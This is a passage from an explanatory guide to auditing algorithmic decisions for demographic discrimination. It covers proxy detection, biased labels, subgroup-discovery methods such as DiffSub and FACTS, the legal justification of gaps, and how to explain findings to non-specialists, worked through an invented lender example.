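*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that training a model to match human explanations and suppress demographic information reduced the differences between groups in plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons people give. A plausible explanation may still be wrong about what the model did.

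*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes the worst case as "double jeopardy", where the patients most affected by discriminatory medical predictions also receive the least reliable explanations. An auditor can detect this only by checking the explanations for that group separately.

### What to report beside every rule

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases that a surrogate fits acceptably and marking the regions where it is unreliable. An auditor should put the following beside each rule:

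- the number of people it covers, their rate of the unfavourable outcome and the rate in a named comparison group
- its precision and recall if it describes an existing group, and how the system treated the members it misses
- any other rules that fit about as well, and how many people they share with it
- how often the rule, or one covering nearly the same people, returned in new samples
- what happened when the auditor changed the named attributes and ran the system again, or a statement that this was impossible
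- for a surrogate, its fidelity and its rate of the unfavourable outcome on new records, both inside and outside the affected group.

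## From who is affected to why

A rule can describe an affected group exactly and reappear in every new sample without explaining why the system treats the group badly. Each condition in the rule may refer to a cause, a proxy for a cause, or an attribute that is common in the group but plays no part in the decisions. The lender may refuse half of the young part-time workers who apply because it penalises youth, because it penalises something young people tend to share, or because fewer of them pass a sensible test.

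### Five reasons for a gap

The table lists the main possible reasons, with invented examples for the lender.

| Reason | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of a protected attribute | The model deducts points for being under 25 | Changing only the age in real records changes decisions |
| Proxy | The model deducts points for holding a youth account | Changing the age does nothing, changing the account does, and the account reveals age |
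| Legitimate requirement that groups meet at different rates | The lender refuses people with large debts, and more under-25s have them | The gap disappears among people with similar debts, and debts predict default in both age groups |
| Biased past decisions | Staff used to refuse young part-time workers without good reason, and the model learned from their decisions | The model repeats the old gap, although young part-time workers who did get loans repaid more often than similar older ones |
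| Too little data | The training data contained few young part-time workers | The model makes many errors about them, and the errors fall as the developer adds records |

An attribute can be both a proxy and a legitimate requirement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system is never given skin colour but learns from twenty years of records to predict default from postcodes. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst point out there that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies for a protected group. An auditor can measure how well a postcode predicts both default and ethnicity, but neither result offsets the other.

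The last two reasons call for different remedies. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested each model on unaltered records. The table gives five of their eight comparisons. Each gap shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model recognised people with a favourable true outcome in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. Proxy strength is the chance that a model using only the other attributes can tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing.

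| Data and groups | Unaltered training data | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its favourable labels reversed | All reversed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| German credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, by ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

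Biased labels widened the gap between groups much more than missing records did, but mainly where the data contained strong proxies for group membership. A model can learn to treat a group worse only if the data indicates who belongs to it. The employment data contains little such information, so the reversed labels led the model to make more unfavourable decisions about both groups, and the gap hardly grew.

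Collecting more records about a group may therefore do little good if those records contain the old prejudice. With 20% of labels reversed, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although only one of these differences exceeded its standard deviation. The results also depend on treating the original labels as correct, and some may already have been biased.

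Ceccon and colleagues look for biased labels without outside information by checking whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in the disadvantaged group. This works for labels reversed at random, but it could miss a consistent prejudice. If staff always refused young part-time workers, a model could easily learn this pattern and would predict those refusals very well. An auditor who suspects such prejudice needs evidence from outside the decisions, such as repayment records.

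### How strongly an attribute reveals a group

Many auditors look for proxies by calculating each attribute's correlation with the protected one. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that this method misses attributes that reveal group membership only at certain values.

Suppose 60 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have a student credit card, and 57 of those 60 are under 25. The correlation between having the card and being under 25 is then 0.15, almost the same as the 0.14 for part-time work. But 95% of cardholders are under 25, compared with a third of part-time workers. A flexible model could use the card to single out 57 young people almost without error.

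Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, therefore looks for the value, or range of values, at which the group's share is highest. The test flags the attribute if that share reaches

threshold = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

where π is the group's share of all applicants, and *B* is how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. With *B* at 19, the threshold for under-25s, who make up 20% of applicants, is 83%. The student card passes it easily, since it is 76 times as common among under-25s as among older people. Part-time work is only twice as common.

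Fixing *B* instead of the threshold applies the same standard to small and large groups. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a value to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group is half the population, but about 614 times if it is 3%. With *B* at 19, the threshold for the 3% group is 37%.

The auditor still has to choose *B*. Sharma suggests using attributes that experts have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. The test examines one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that reveal a group only in combination. It also doesn't show whether the model uses an attribute. To check that, the auditor has to change the attribute and run the model again.

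### From a neighbourhood to an ethnic group

Sharma's test needs each applicant's protected attribute, or at least an estimate of it. When the records contain neither, an auditor may still be able to infer a rule about an ethnic group from public statistics. In an invented example from Ruggieri and colleagues, a bank gives a bad credit rating to 25% of all applicants in New York, but to 95% of those in one neighbourhood. According to census data, 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black.

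Among 100 applicants from the neighbourhood, 80 are black if the applicants match the census. The bank rated 95 of the 100 bad and five good. Even if all five good ratings went to black applicants, 75 of the 80 black applicants were still rated bad. Their rate of bad ratings is therefore at least 75/80 = 93.75%, which is 3.75 times the rate for the city. In the terms of the original rule search, the extended lift is at least 3.75.

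This shows that the bank's treatment of the neighbourhood mostly affects black residents, but it doesn't show that the bank treats them worse than their neighbours. If all five good ratings went to black applicants, the bank rated 75 of the 80 black applicants bad and all 20 of the others, who therefore did slightly worse. If all five went to the others, the bank rated all 80 black applicants bad but only 15 of the other 20.

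Nor does it establish anything about black applicants in the rest of the city. For that, the auditor also needs to know what share of the city's black applicants live in the neighbourhood. Let *r* be the rate of bad ratings in the neighbourhood, *g* the group's share of its applicants, and *h* the share of the group's applicants who live there. The lowest possible rate for the whole group is

minimum rate = (*h* / *g*) × (*g* + *r* − 1)

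The last bracket is the smallest possible share of the neighbourhood's applicants who both belong to the group and have a bad rating. Dividing by *g* gives the minimum rate among group members who live there, and multiplying by *h* extends it to the whole group, cautiously assuming that no group member elsewhere has a bad rating. If a tenth of the city's black applicants live in the neighbourhood, the minimum for the whole group is 9.4%, well below the city's 25%, so the auditor can't conclude anything.

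Ruggieri and colleagues checked the method on the German credit data by hiding the attributes they had listed as potentially discriminatory. Among customers with a troubled credit history, low savings, no checking account and several years at the same address, 2.7% had the bad label, compared with 16.7% of those aged 30 or under. They then supposed that an auditor also knew that 95% of these younger customers were women who were not single, and that 70% of such women in the group were 30 or under. The formula gives a rate of at least 8.6% for these women, or 3.19 times the group's average. The true ratio, calculated from the hidden attributes, was 3.37.

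The inference is sensitive to the group's share. If the auditor knew only that at least 90% of the younger customers were women who were not single, the guaranteed ratio would fall from 3.19 to 1.93. The inference also needs detailed statistics. The researchers could infer 390 rules with a ratio of at least 4 when they used background facts of any length, but when they limited the facts to three conditions, which is closer to what a census publishes, their best result was two rules with a ratio of 2.45.

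The formula gives no information unless *g* and *r* add up to more than 100%. In the vocational cluster of the Dutch student-grant audit, *g* is an estimated 41% and *r* is 50%, which add up to only 91%, so it is possible that none of the students with a non-European migration background had the "high risk" label. Narrower rules would have been much more informative, because where DUO labelled everyone with a certain course and distance "high risk", every student there with a non-European background must have had the label.

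### Proxies in the explanation of one decision

Group statistics don't show whether a proxy affected the decision about a particular person. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) looks for proxies in *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other attributes, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. To find one, a program starts with all the facts and tries removing each in turn. If somebody with the remaining facts could get a different decision, the program puts the fact back.

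Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. In their simplified version of the German credit data, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so among car buyers, any single applicant must be a man. They call an attribute a proxy if, in some context, its value proves something about the protected attribute that the context alone does not.

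Their example is Yahya, a man the model rates as a good risk. Five facts guarantee this rating: his age, his savings, the length of his loan, that he is buying a car, and that he is single. His sex isn't among them, so the explanation looks neutral. But the last two facts together fit only men, so no woman in the data could get a good rating for the same reasons.

Changing Yahya's sex and running the model again would be a poor test, because it would turn him into a single woman buying a car, and the data contains no such person. Sonna and Grastien prove that wherever there is a proxy of this kind, two systems can make identical decisions about every real person while only one of them fails the test, because they differ in how they would treat impossible people.

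A proxy in an explanation doesn't settle whether the decision was fair. Sonna and Grastien compare Yahya, a single man, with women who have the same age, savings and loan length but may differ in marital status and loan purpose. The model also rates these women as good risks if they are not single, so the researchers consider Yahya's rating fair. They conclude that an explanation may sometimes need a proxy, or even the protected attribute, for equally able people to be treated alike. Their verdict depends on treating a single man and a woman who is not single as equivalent, an assumption the auditor has to defend.

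The definition is also all or nothing. If just one unmarried woman applied for a car loan, being single would no longer prove that a car buyer is a man, although it would reveal almost as much about the buyer's sex as before. Sharma's measure, by contrast, would barely change. So far the approach is a proof of concept, tried on a simple neural network with ten yes/no attributes.

### Comparing two populations within a subgroup

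Ordinary rule searches compare a subgroup with the whole dataset, but a claim of discrimination usually concerns two populations, such as women and men. Xu and Vreeken search for *differential subgroups*, in which members of two populations share certain characteristics but have very different outcomes. Their program, DiffSub, gives each subgroup *s* the score

score = *G*(*s*) × *E*(*s*) − λ*C*(*s*)

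*E* is the difference between the two populations' outcomes within the subgroup. DiffSub measures it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two outcome distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

*G* is higher for larger subgroups. It is the square root of the product of the shares of the two populations that belong to the subgroup, raised to the power γ. If either population is absent from the subgroup, *G* is zero. The user sets γ, and results in the researchers' tests were stable for values between 0.1 and 0.3.

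The table compares the lender's applicants under 25 with the older ones, with γ at 0.2.

| Subgroup | Refused, under 25 | Refused, 25 or over | *E* | *G* | *G* × *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 17.5% | 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| Part-time | 50% | 12.5% | 0.086 | 0.71 | 0.061 |
| Not part-time | 23.3% | 18.2% | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Part-time workers have by far the highest score, so DiffSub would report that the ages differ most among them.

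*C* is the *covariate dependence*, which measures how much outcomes within the subgroup still depend on people's other attributes. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of part-time workers with large debts and 10% of other part-time workers, whatever their age. If 80% of young part-time workers have large debts but only 5% of older ones do, the refusal rates are 50% and 12.5%, as in the table, although the lender ignores age. *C* would be high because the risk of refusal varies greatly with debt. The user sets λ, which determines how heavily DiffSub penalises this dependence. With λ near zero, DiffSub finds the largest overall disparities, while a higher λ makes it favour subgroups in which the other recorded attributes explain little.

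DiffSub starts with soft limits, so that an applicant can belong partly to a subgroup, and adjusts all the limits in small steps that raise the score, rather than trying every rule. It gradually sharpens the limits until each person is either in or out, and drops the conditions that don't matter. It calculates *C* by using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate how outcomes depend on the attributes.

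### When the difference has a causal reading

Xu and Vreeken prove that a difference within a subgroup can have a causal meaning, which depends on how the populations came about.

| Relationship | Example | Meaning of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes influence who is in each population | Doctors give a drug to sicker patients | The drug's effect in the subgroup, if *C* = 0 and the data contain the attributes needed to adjust for the doctors' choices |
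| Chance decides who is in each population | A randomised trial | The drug's effect, whatever *C* is |
| Membership influences the attributes | Sex influences occupation, which influences pay | The direct effect of sex with the attributes held constant, if *C* = 0 |
| Membership works only through the attributes | Sex influences pay only through occupation | If *C* = 0, there can be no difference |

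The last row gives a test for a direct effect. If *C* is zero, everyone from the same population in the subgroup faces the same risk, whatever their other attributes. If population membership affects risk only through those attributes, two people with identical attributes face the same risk, whichever population they come from. If both are true, the populations have equal outcomes in the subgroup. A subgroup with no covariate dependence but a clear difference in outcomes between the populations is therefore evidence of a direct effect. In the debt example, DiffSub could find no such subgroup, because young and older part-time workers with the same debts fare equally.

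These conditions are hard to meet. The proofs apply when *C* is exactly zero, but DiffSub can only estimate *C*, and for numerical outcomes it compares averages instead of whole distributions. Both populations must also be present at every combination of attributes. The most serious problem is that *C* accounts only for recorded attributes, so it could be zero even if the real cause is missing from the data. Including an attribute that is a consequence of the treatment can also invalidate the result. Xu and Vreeken advise treating the subgroups as hypotheses.

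### How DiffSub performed

The researchers first created artificial data with a planted subgroup, which was defined by two attributes and covered 30% of the records. Membership of one population changed the outcome by 1 outside the subgroup and by 1.5 to 4 inside it. They scored each program on how closely its subgroup matched the planted one, using a measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high.

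DiffSub outperformed the other methods in simulated trials, observational studies and comparisons of demographic groups, and it improved as the planted effect grew. Ordinary subgroup discovery failed because it looks for groups that differ from the whole population. One program that uses trees to find treatment effects did well in trials but poorly in observational data, and another did the reverse. But the planted group was defined by exactly the kind of rule DiffSub looks for, and outcomes within the group still depended on other attributes. The results show that DiffSub can find such a group, but they don't test the causal interpretation.

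A benchmark with known treatment effects gives better evidence for the penalty on *C*. DiffSub's error in estimating the effects was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it. Two tree-based methods had errors of 2.17 and 2.33. A model that does not produce readable rules had the lowest error, 1.19.

Xu and Vreeken also searched records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals for differences in mortality between men and women. An ordinary search returned patients under 74 without coronary or cerebrovascular disease. They died less often than average, but mortality differed little between the sexes. DiffSub returned non-black patients with diabetes but without high blood pressure or cerebrovascular disease. Men in this group died substantially more often than women, although the group's overall mortality was not high. Earlier clinical research also found higher mortality among men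 with diabetes than among women with diabetes. Xu and Vreeken say that their result doesn't establish a cause and needs clinical investigation.

### Which changes would reverse a refusal

Another way to investigate a gap is to ask what refused people would have to change to get a favourable decision. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, introduced FACTS, a program that compares such changes between protected groups. It works as follows:

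1. Among people with the unfavourable outcome, find rules that cover enough members of both protected groups.
2. Collect candidate changes from combinations of attribute values that are common among people with the favourable outcome.
3. Apply each relevant change to everyone a rule covers, run the model again, and calculate the share of each protected group whose outcome is reversed.
4. Rank the rules by how much the two groups' results differ.

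In one example, a model predicts who in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000. The rule covers sales workers aged 41 to 50 whom the model predicted to have a low income. The table shows how often changing their occupation would reverse the prediction.

| New occupation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Executive or managerial | 39.74% | 6.94% |
| Professional speciality | 28.21% | 6.94% |
| Technical support | 19.23% | 0% |
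| Administrative or clerical | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the first row fit 31 of 78 men and 5 of 72 women. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up points for each attribute. In an ordinary model of this kind, the same change of occupation adds the same number of points for everyone, so the gap does not show that women get less credit for becoming managers. A larger share of the men must already have been close to the cut-off. To find out why, the auditor would still have to check whether the model uses sex itself or attributes that differ between these men and women.

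The ranking depends heavily on the definition of fairness. If the measure is the cost of a single change that works for at least 30% of each sex, this subgroup ranks first, because no such change exists for the women. If the change has to work for 70%, the subgroup counts as fair, because no such change exists for either sex. If the measure is the share of each sex that some change would help, the subgroup ranks 275th. Kavouras and colleagues recommend using as many measures as possible.

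FACTS can also propose changes that are useless as advice. For unmarried white people aged 41 to 50, it found that getting married would reverse the prediction for 70% of the women, while no change worked that often for the men. It therefore reported bias against men. An auditor should exclude such changes before treating a difference in remedies as a disadvantage. The auditor should also remember that changing one attribute in real life can change others, which the edited record leaves the same. For example, someone who moves into management will probably also work different hours.

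### Whether the reason is a justification

Finding the true cause of a gap does not show that the gap is unlawful. Under the EU Council's directive on racial and ethnic origin, a rule that would otherwise count as indirect discrimination is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. National law may allow statistics as evidence of disadvantage. Once a complainant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. A well-tested rule from an audit can therefore help shift the burden of proof to the lender, but it does not decide the case.

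Whether a proxy is used deliberately also matters. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) distinguishes a company that deliberately hides ethnic discrimination behind postcodes from one whose algorithm discriminates by accident. The law can usually treat accidental discrimination, which is probably more common, as indirect discrimination. In October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), the French Defender of Rights ruled that Meta's system for showing job advertisements on Facebook discriminates indirectly by sex, but Meta rejected the ruling.

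A Danish housing law shows that a rule can be hard to classify even when its text is public. The law requires some disadvantaged areas to reduce their share of public family housing if more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Tenants who faced losing their homes challenged it. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 18 December, explains that ethnic origin depends on several factors, and that country of birth or nationality alone does not establish it. The Danish court must decide whether the criterion is based on ethnic origin. If it is, the discrimination could be direct.

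If it finds indirect discrimination instead, it must weigh the government's aim of social cohesion against the harm to tenants, including their right to respect for the home. It must also ask whether the law pursues that aim consistently, since equally disadvantaged areas with fewer such residents are not subject to the obligation. An auditor could measure that difference between areas, and an auditor of the lender could measure how much less accurately it would predict defaults without postcodes. Rule-finding methods cannot determine whether the aim is legitimate or how much accuracy a lender should give up to avoid disadvantaging a group.

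## Explaining the result to non-specialists

An auditor who has found which group a system treats unfavourably, and perhaps why, must still explain the finding to people who will never see the data but have to act on it, by changing the system, deciding a case or contesting a decision. Even an accurate explanation can lead them to take the wrong action.

### Who the readers are

| Reader | What they must be able to do afterwards | What they need |
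|---|---|---|
| Official in charge of the system | Decide whether to keep, change or suspend it | The size of the group and the gap, the likely reason, and who else a change would affect |
| Case worker | Decide one person's case without treating the rule as a verdict | How many people in the group got each outcome, and what to check about this person |
| Affected person | Understand their own decision and decide whether to contest it | Which of their data counted, and what would have changed the result |
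| Judge | Decide whether the figures point to discrimination | Counts, comparison groups, uncertainty, and the choices the auditor made |

Many organisations rely on case workers to catch a system's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. The lender therefore can't assume that its staff will notice a problem with young part-time applicants if nobody points it out.

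One option is to present the explanation with the individual case. Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti (2025) describe a program called IFAC that checks each prediction for unfairness and uncertainty. If it finds either, it withholds the prediction or intervenes. Its explanation describes the at-risk subgroup the person belongs to and gives the result of situation testing, which compares the person with similar people. For the 23-year-old shop worker in the earlier example, the lender's staff might read that the lender refuses half of young part-time workers, and that it refused five of the ten most similar applicants under 25 but only one of the ten most similar older applicants.

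### Common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake a description for a cause. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of a college that accepts 50% of men and 42% of women. The college accepts men and women at the same rate when they apply for the same subject with similar test scores. That rate ranges from 20% for low scorers in the more competitive subject to 80% for high scorers in the other. Women have a lower overall acceptance rate because more of them choose the more competitive subject. "The college accepts fewer women" is a correct description, but many readers would conclude from it that the college penalises women.

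Another mistake is to read "more likely" as "all" or "nearly all". The lender refuses young part-time workers unusually often, yet half of them get a loan. Some readers also turn the statement around and assume that most refused applicants are young part-time workers, when they make up only 250 of the 2,000.

Readers also tend to remember a striking ratio and forget what it compares. All the ratios in this table are correct.

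| Young part-time workers compared with | Refusal rate in the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Other applicants under 25 | 23.3% | 2.1 |
| All applicants | 20% | 2.5 |
| Everyone else | 18.4% | 2.7 |
| Part-time workers aged 25 or over | 12.5% | 4 |

People can quote the first ratio to play the problem down or the last to make it sound dramatic. A ratio is even less informative without the underlying rates, because a rise from 2% to 5% also gives a ratio of 2.5.

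Finally, wording can lead readers to blame the group for how the system treats it. "Young part-time workers fail the credit check more often" suggests that something is wrong with the applicants. "The lender refuses young part-time workers more often" describes the same numbers without suggesting this. In the Dutch student-grant case, "half of these students were high risk" sounds as if half of them had probably cheated, but "high risk" was only the label DUO's algorithm gave them. Making the organisation the subject of the sentence usually avoids this problem.

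### Experiments with readers

In *Better Decision Support through Exploratory Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2014), Berendt and Preibusch tested whether a decision tool should hide protected attributes or draw attention to them. They recruited 215 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About three quarters had never worked with data mining or statistics. Roughly half played bank clerks who granted or refused loans. The others played staff at an anti-discrimination agency who predicted the bank's decisions.

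Each participant judged six loan requests with the help of four rules, which the tool displayed as bars for or against the loan. The instructions told everyone not to discriminate by age, nationality, sex or marital status. The tool came in three versions:

- *Hidden*: none of the rules mentioned these attributes.
- *Highlighted*: two of the four rules mentioned one of them, and the tool coloured those rules red.
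- *Unmarked*: the rules were the same as in the highlighted version, but without the colour.

In the last two versions, counting all four rules led to the wrong answer, while ignoring the two discriminatory rules led to the correct one. In both roles, participants made significantly more correct decisions when attributes were hidden or highlighted than when they were unmarked. For example, agency workers got 184 of 240 decisions (76.7%) right when attributes were hidden.

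Participants also marked which of twelve possible reasons had counted for or against the loan, and the best version of the tool for this depended on their job. Bank clerks gave the most accurate and least discriminatory reasons when the tool hid the protected attributes. Agency workers were best at identifying the factors behind the rules, including the discriminatory ones, when the tool highlighted those attributes, but the difference from the hidden version was not significant at the study's 1% level (*p* = 0.02). The lender's case workers might therefore decide more fairly without seeing an applicant's age, but an official or judge who is checking for discrimination needs to see it.

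Some participants still used an attribute when it was hidden. Even among bank clerks who saw the version without it, between 3% and 14% gave at least one discriminatory reason, probably depending on the task. Some participants seem to have assumed that applicants with children were married, although nobody had told them so.

In their comments, some participants also treated sex and nationality as grounds of discrimination but overlooked age and marital status. Others saw no problem when a protected attribute counted in an applicant's favour. Readers told only that the lender treats older part-time workers well may therefore not realise that it treats younger ones worse. An explanation of the loan rule should state this disadvantage directly and mention that age is a protected attribute.

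Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. More than half believed they had answered correctly, but the correlation between this belief and their number of correct decisions was only 0.26. Asking readers whether an explanation is clear is therefore a weak test. An auditor should ask questions with right answers, such as "Of 100 young part-time applicants, about how many got a loan?" or "Were most of the refused applicants young part-time workers?"

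Wang and colleagues tested DiscriLens, an interactive program that displays subgroups in which a model treats two populations differently. It shows overlapping subgroups as clusters of circles, next to a grid of the conditions that define them. Sixteen engineering postgraduates with experience in machine learning used both DiscriLens and a simpler display that combined overlapping shapes with a searchable table. After a 20-minute tutorial, they answered questions such as which person would face the most discrimination, or whom two models would both disadvantage.

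The participants worked faster with DiscriLens, and their answers were significantly more accurate in every comparison but one. They also rated it easier to understand, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Ten of the 16 said it looked complicated at first glance. An official or a claimant would probably not have a tutorial or a technical degree, so these results are weak evidence of how such readers would manage.

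The participants in Berendt and Preibusch's experiment were closer to ordinary readers, but they judged single loan requests with artificial rules rather than reading a finding about an affected group. Auditors who write for the public should therefore test their own texts.

### Short rules and supporting attributes

Short rules are easy to remember, but experts may not trust them. Gamberger and Lavrač (2002), in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, write that medical experts dislike short rules and want as much supporting evidence as possible. They cite a 1993 paper for this claim and did not test it. The heart specialist in their project, however, asked them to limit the number of conditions, and chose five rules with at most three conditions each.

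They solved this by keeping the rule short and listing other typical attributes separately. They call the conditions in the rule *principal factors* and the additional attributes *supporting factors*. One rule for coronary heart disease covers women over 63 with a body mass index above 25. Its supporting factors are a family history of the disease, high blood pressure and slightly unfavourable cholesterol levels.

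The program finds supporting factors by comparing the patients covered by a rule with all the healthy people in the data, one attribute at a time. It lists the attributes whose distributions differ significantly at the 5% level, and the expert decides which to keep. A supporting factor may therefore be typical of all patients, not just of this group. If an auditor compared refused young part-time workers with all accepted applicants, large debts might appear on the list only because the lender refuses many people with large debts, whatever their age. The auditor should also compare the group with other refused applicants.

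Supporting attributes help a specialist recognise the group, but a lay reader may mistake them for reasons why the group was treated unfavourably. This could easily happen with the older students in the Dutch vocational cluster. An explanation for the public should either leave them out or put them in a separate sentence, such as "Many people in this group also rent their homes, but this may have nothing to do with the refusals."

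Experts can also be too easily convinced by a rule that makes sense to them. The heart specialist accepted only rules whose conditions seemed medically reasonable together. One of these rules, for men over 46 with a family history of heart disease, covered 26.8% of the healthy men in the original data but 77.8% of those in a new sample, which fits seven out of nine men. That sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a plausible rule may fail on new people. In a discrimination audit, the rule that seems most plausible may be the one that matches a stereotype.

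### Sentences, tables, charts and dashboards

The experiments above do not compare a plain sentence with a table or a chart, so the choice between them has to depend on what each can show.

A sentence is the best way to give one comparison, such as 250 refusals among 500 young part-time workers and 1,750 among the other 9,500 applicants. A sentence with more than two or three pairs of numbers is hard to follow. A small table can show all four combinations of age and working hours, so readers can see that the refusal rate is high only for people who are both young and part-time. The table should give counts as well as percentages, because 50% of 500 people is much stronger evidence than 50% of four.

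A density plot shows how the values of one attribute are distributed. Gamberger and Lavrač draw patients above a horizontal line and healthy people below it, with separate curves for the whole population and for the people a rule covers. The curves clearly show that a rule misses some patients and includes some healthy people, which helps keep readers from taking "more likely" to mean "all". In their data, the ages of patients and healthy people were similar overall, but the groups the rules picked out differed clearly in age. However, each plot shows only one attribute, so the lender would need separate plots for part-time workers and everyone else to show how age and part-time work combine.

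A parallel-coordinate plot gives each attribute its own vertical axis and joins a group's values with a line. It can show many attributes side by side, as in the City of Amsterdam's chart comparing a cluster's averages with everyone else's. Like the density plot, it does not show combinations of attributes. Lay readers may also mistake the slope between two axes for a trend, although the order of the axes is arbitrary.

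Interactive charts can show how much a finding depends on a judgement. In DiscriLens, the user chooses which attributes may justify a difference in outcomes. A professor tried it on students' test scores and at first found no subgroup in which the results of male and female students differed by more than 25 percentage points. Such subgroups appeared when the professor stopped accepting days of absence and one other attribute as justifications. Officials who can make such changes themselves may grasp more quickly that "no discrimination found" depends on what the auditor counted as a fair reason.

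In *ASDF-Dashboard*, Schäfer and Wiese (2022) present a web page meant for non-experts as well as experts. The user uploads a dataset with a model's predictions, and the program clusters the records and derives a rule from each cluster. It then displays each group's size and several fairness measures, a table of the rules, and a ranking of the five most disadvantaged or favoured groups. Schäfer and Wiese report no tests with users.

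Parts of the display could confuse the readers it is meant for. A radar chart, which looks like a spider's web, shows the average size of the gaps across all groups but not their direction, so readers can't tell from it who is worse off. For individual groups, a positive number means discrimination and a negative one means favouritism, but many people would expect the reverse.

The dashboard also shows each cluster beside the rule derived from it, although the rule may cover very different people from those in the cluster. In a sample analysis of COMPAS data, the rule derived from one small cluster was "African-American men charged with felonies", which covers 1,836 defendants. For another cluster, the model treated the members much like everyone else but slightly disadvantaged the people covered by the rule. A reader who applied the cluster's figures to the rule would miss this disadvantage.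 A public version should show only the rule and the figures for the people it covers.

### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can turn records into fluent sentences that may not be true. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, measured the accuracy of the sentences produced by SLED, a program that describes where two models' predictions differ. SLED does not look for affected groups, but an auditor could test descriptions of such groups in much the same way.

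SLED starts with random artificial records and adjusts them in small steps until the two models give different outputs. It also creates a second set of records for which the models give the same output. To keep the records realistic, it penalises their distance from ten real examples, with a weight of 10 if a record is too far from them and 0.05 otherwise. A language model then takes both sets as input and describes how they differ.

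To score the description, the researchers give another language model the description and a record, and ask it whether the two models being compared would agree on that record. They call the share of correct answers *faithfulness* if the records were used to write the description, and *simulatability* if the records are new, real ones. The two models agree on half of the new records, so guessing would score 0.50.

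| Data | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of attributes (10 tasks) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Text (3 tasks) | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Simulatability is a more useful measure than faithfulness. Descriptions written from as few as five records were highly faithful, possibly because the language model listed the details of those records instead of finding a pattern. When the researchers removed the penalty for unrealistic records, simulatability on the tabular data fell to about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

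The researchers also tested the descriptions on ten people, all studying for at least a bachelor's degree in computer science. The participants predicted correctly 63.5% of the time, less often than the language model did on either kind of data. They still rated the descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness and 3.86 for understandability. A test that uses a language model as the reader may therefore overestimate how much people learn, and lay readers might do worse than computer science students.

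Language models don't always write simply either. SLED's description for a wine quality dataset combines numerical limits on acidity, sulphur dioxide, density, sugar and alcohol in one very long sentence.

An auditor who adapts this test should also allow for the group's size. Suppose a description of the young part-time workers lets readers classify 90% of members and 90% of other applicants correctly. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would score 90%. But among the lender's 10,000 applicants, they would pick out 450 of the 500 members and 950 of the other 9,500 applicants, so only 32% of the people they picked would belong to the group.

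A safer use of a language model is to reword a rule that the auditor has already checked. The auditor can then confirm that the new version keeps every number, condition and comparison group and does not add a causal claim.

### The loan rule, badly and well explained

Suppose the lender publishes this summary:

> Being under 25 and working part-time makes customers 2.5 times more likely to fail our credit check. Staff should be aware of this high-risk group.

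The word "makes" implies a cause, but the result is only a description. The ratio is given without a comparison group or the underlying rates, so readers can't tell that half of these customers got a loan. The words "fail" and "high-risk" imply that the applicants are at fault, although the lender doesn't know how many of those it refused would have repaid. The last sentence might even lead staff to refuse more of these customers.

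A better version would be:

> The lender received 10,000 loan applications. Of these, 500 came from people who were under 25 and worked part-time. The lender refused 250 of them, or 50 in every 100. It refused 1,750 of the other 9,500 applicants, or about 18 in every 100. Refusals were much less common among people who were only young or only part-time, at about 23 in every 100 for applicants under 25 who did not work part-time, and 12 or 13 in every 100 for part-time workers aged 25 or over. Half of the young part-time workers got a loan, and most of the people the lender refused were not in this group. These figures do not show why the lender refused young part-time workers more often. It may have counted their age or working hours against them, or something else that many of them share, such as a short credit history. It is also not known how many of the people refused would have repaid.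 If the lender refused your application, these figures can't explain that decision, but you can ask the lender for its reasons.

This is several times as long, but each paragraph prevents a likely misunderstanding. If space is short, the first paragraph and the statement that the reason is unknown are the parts to keep.

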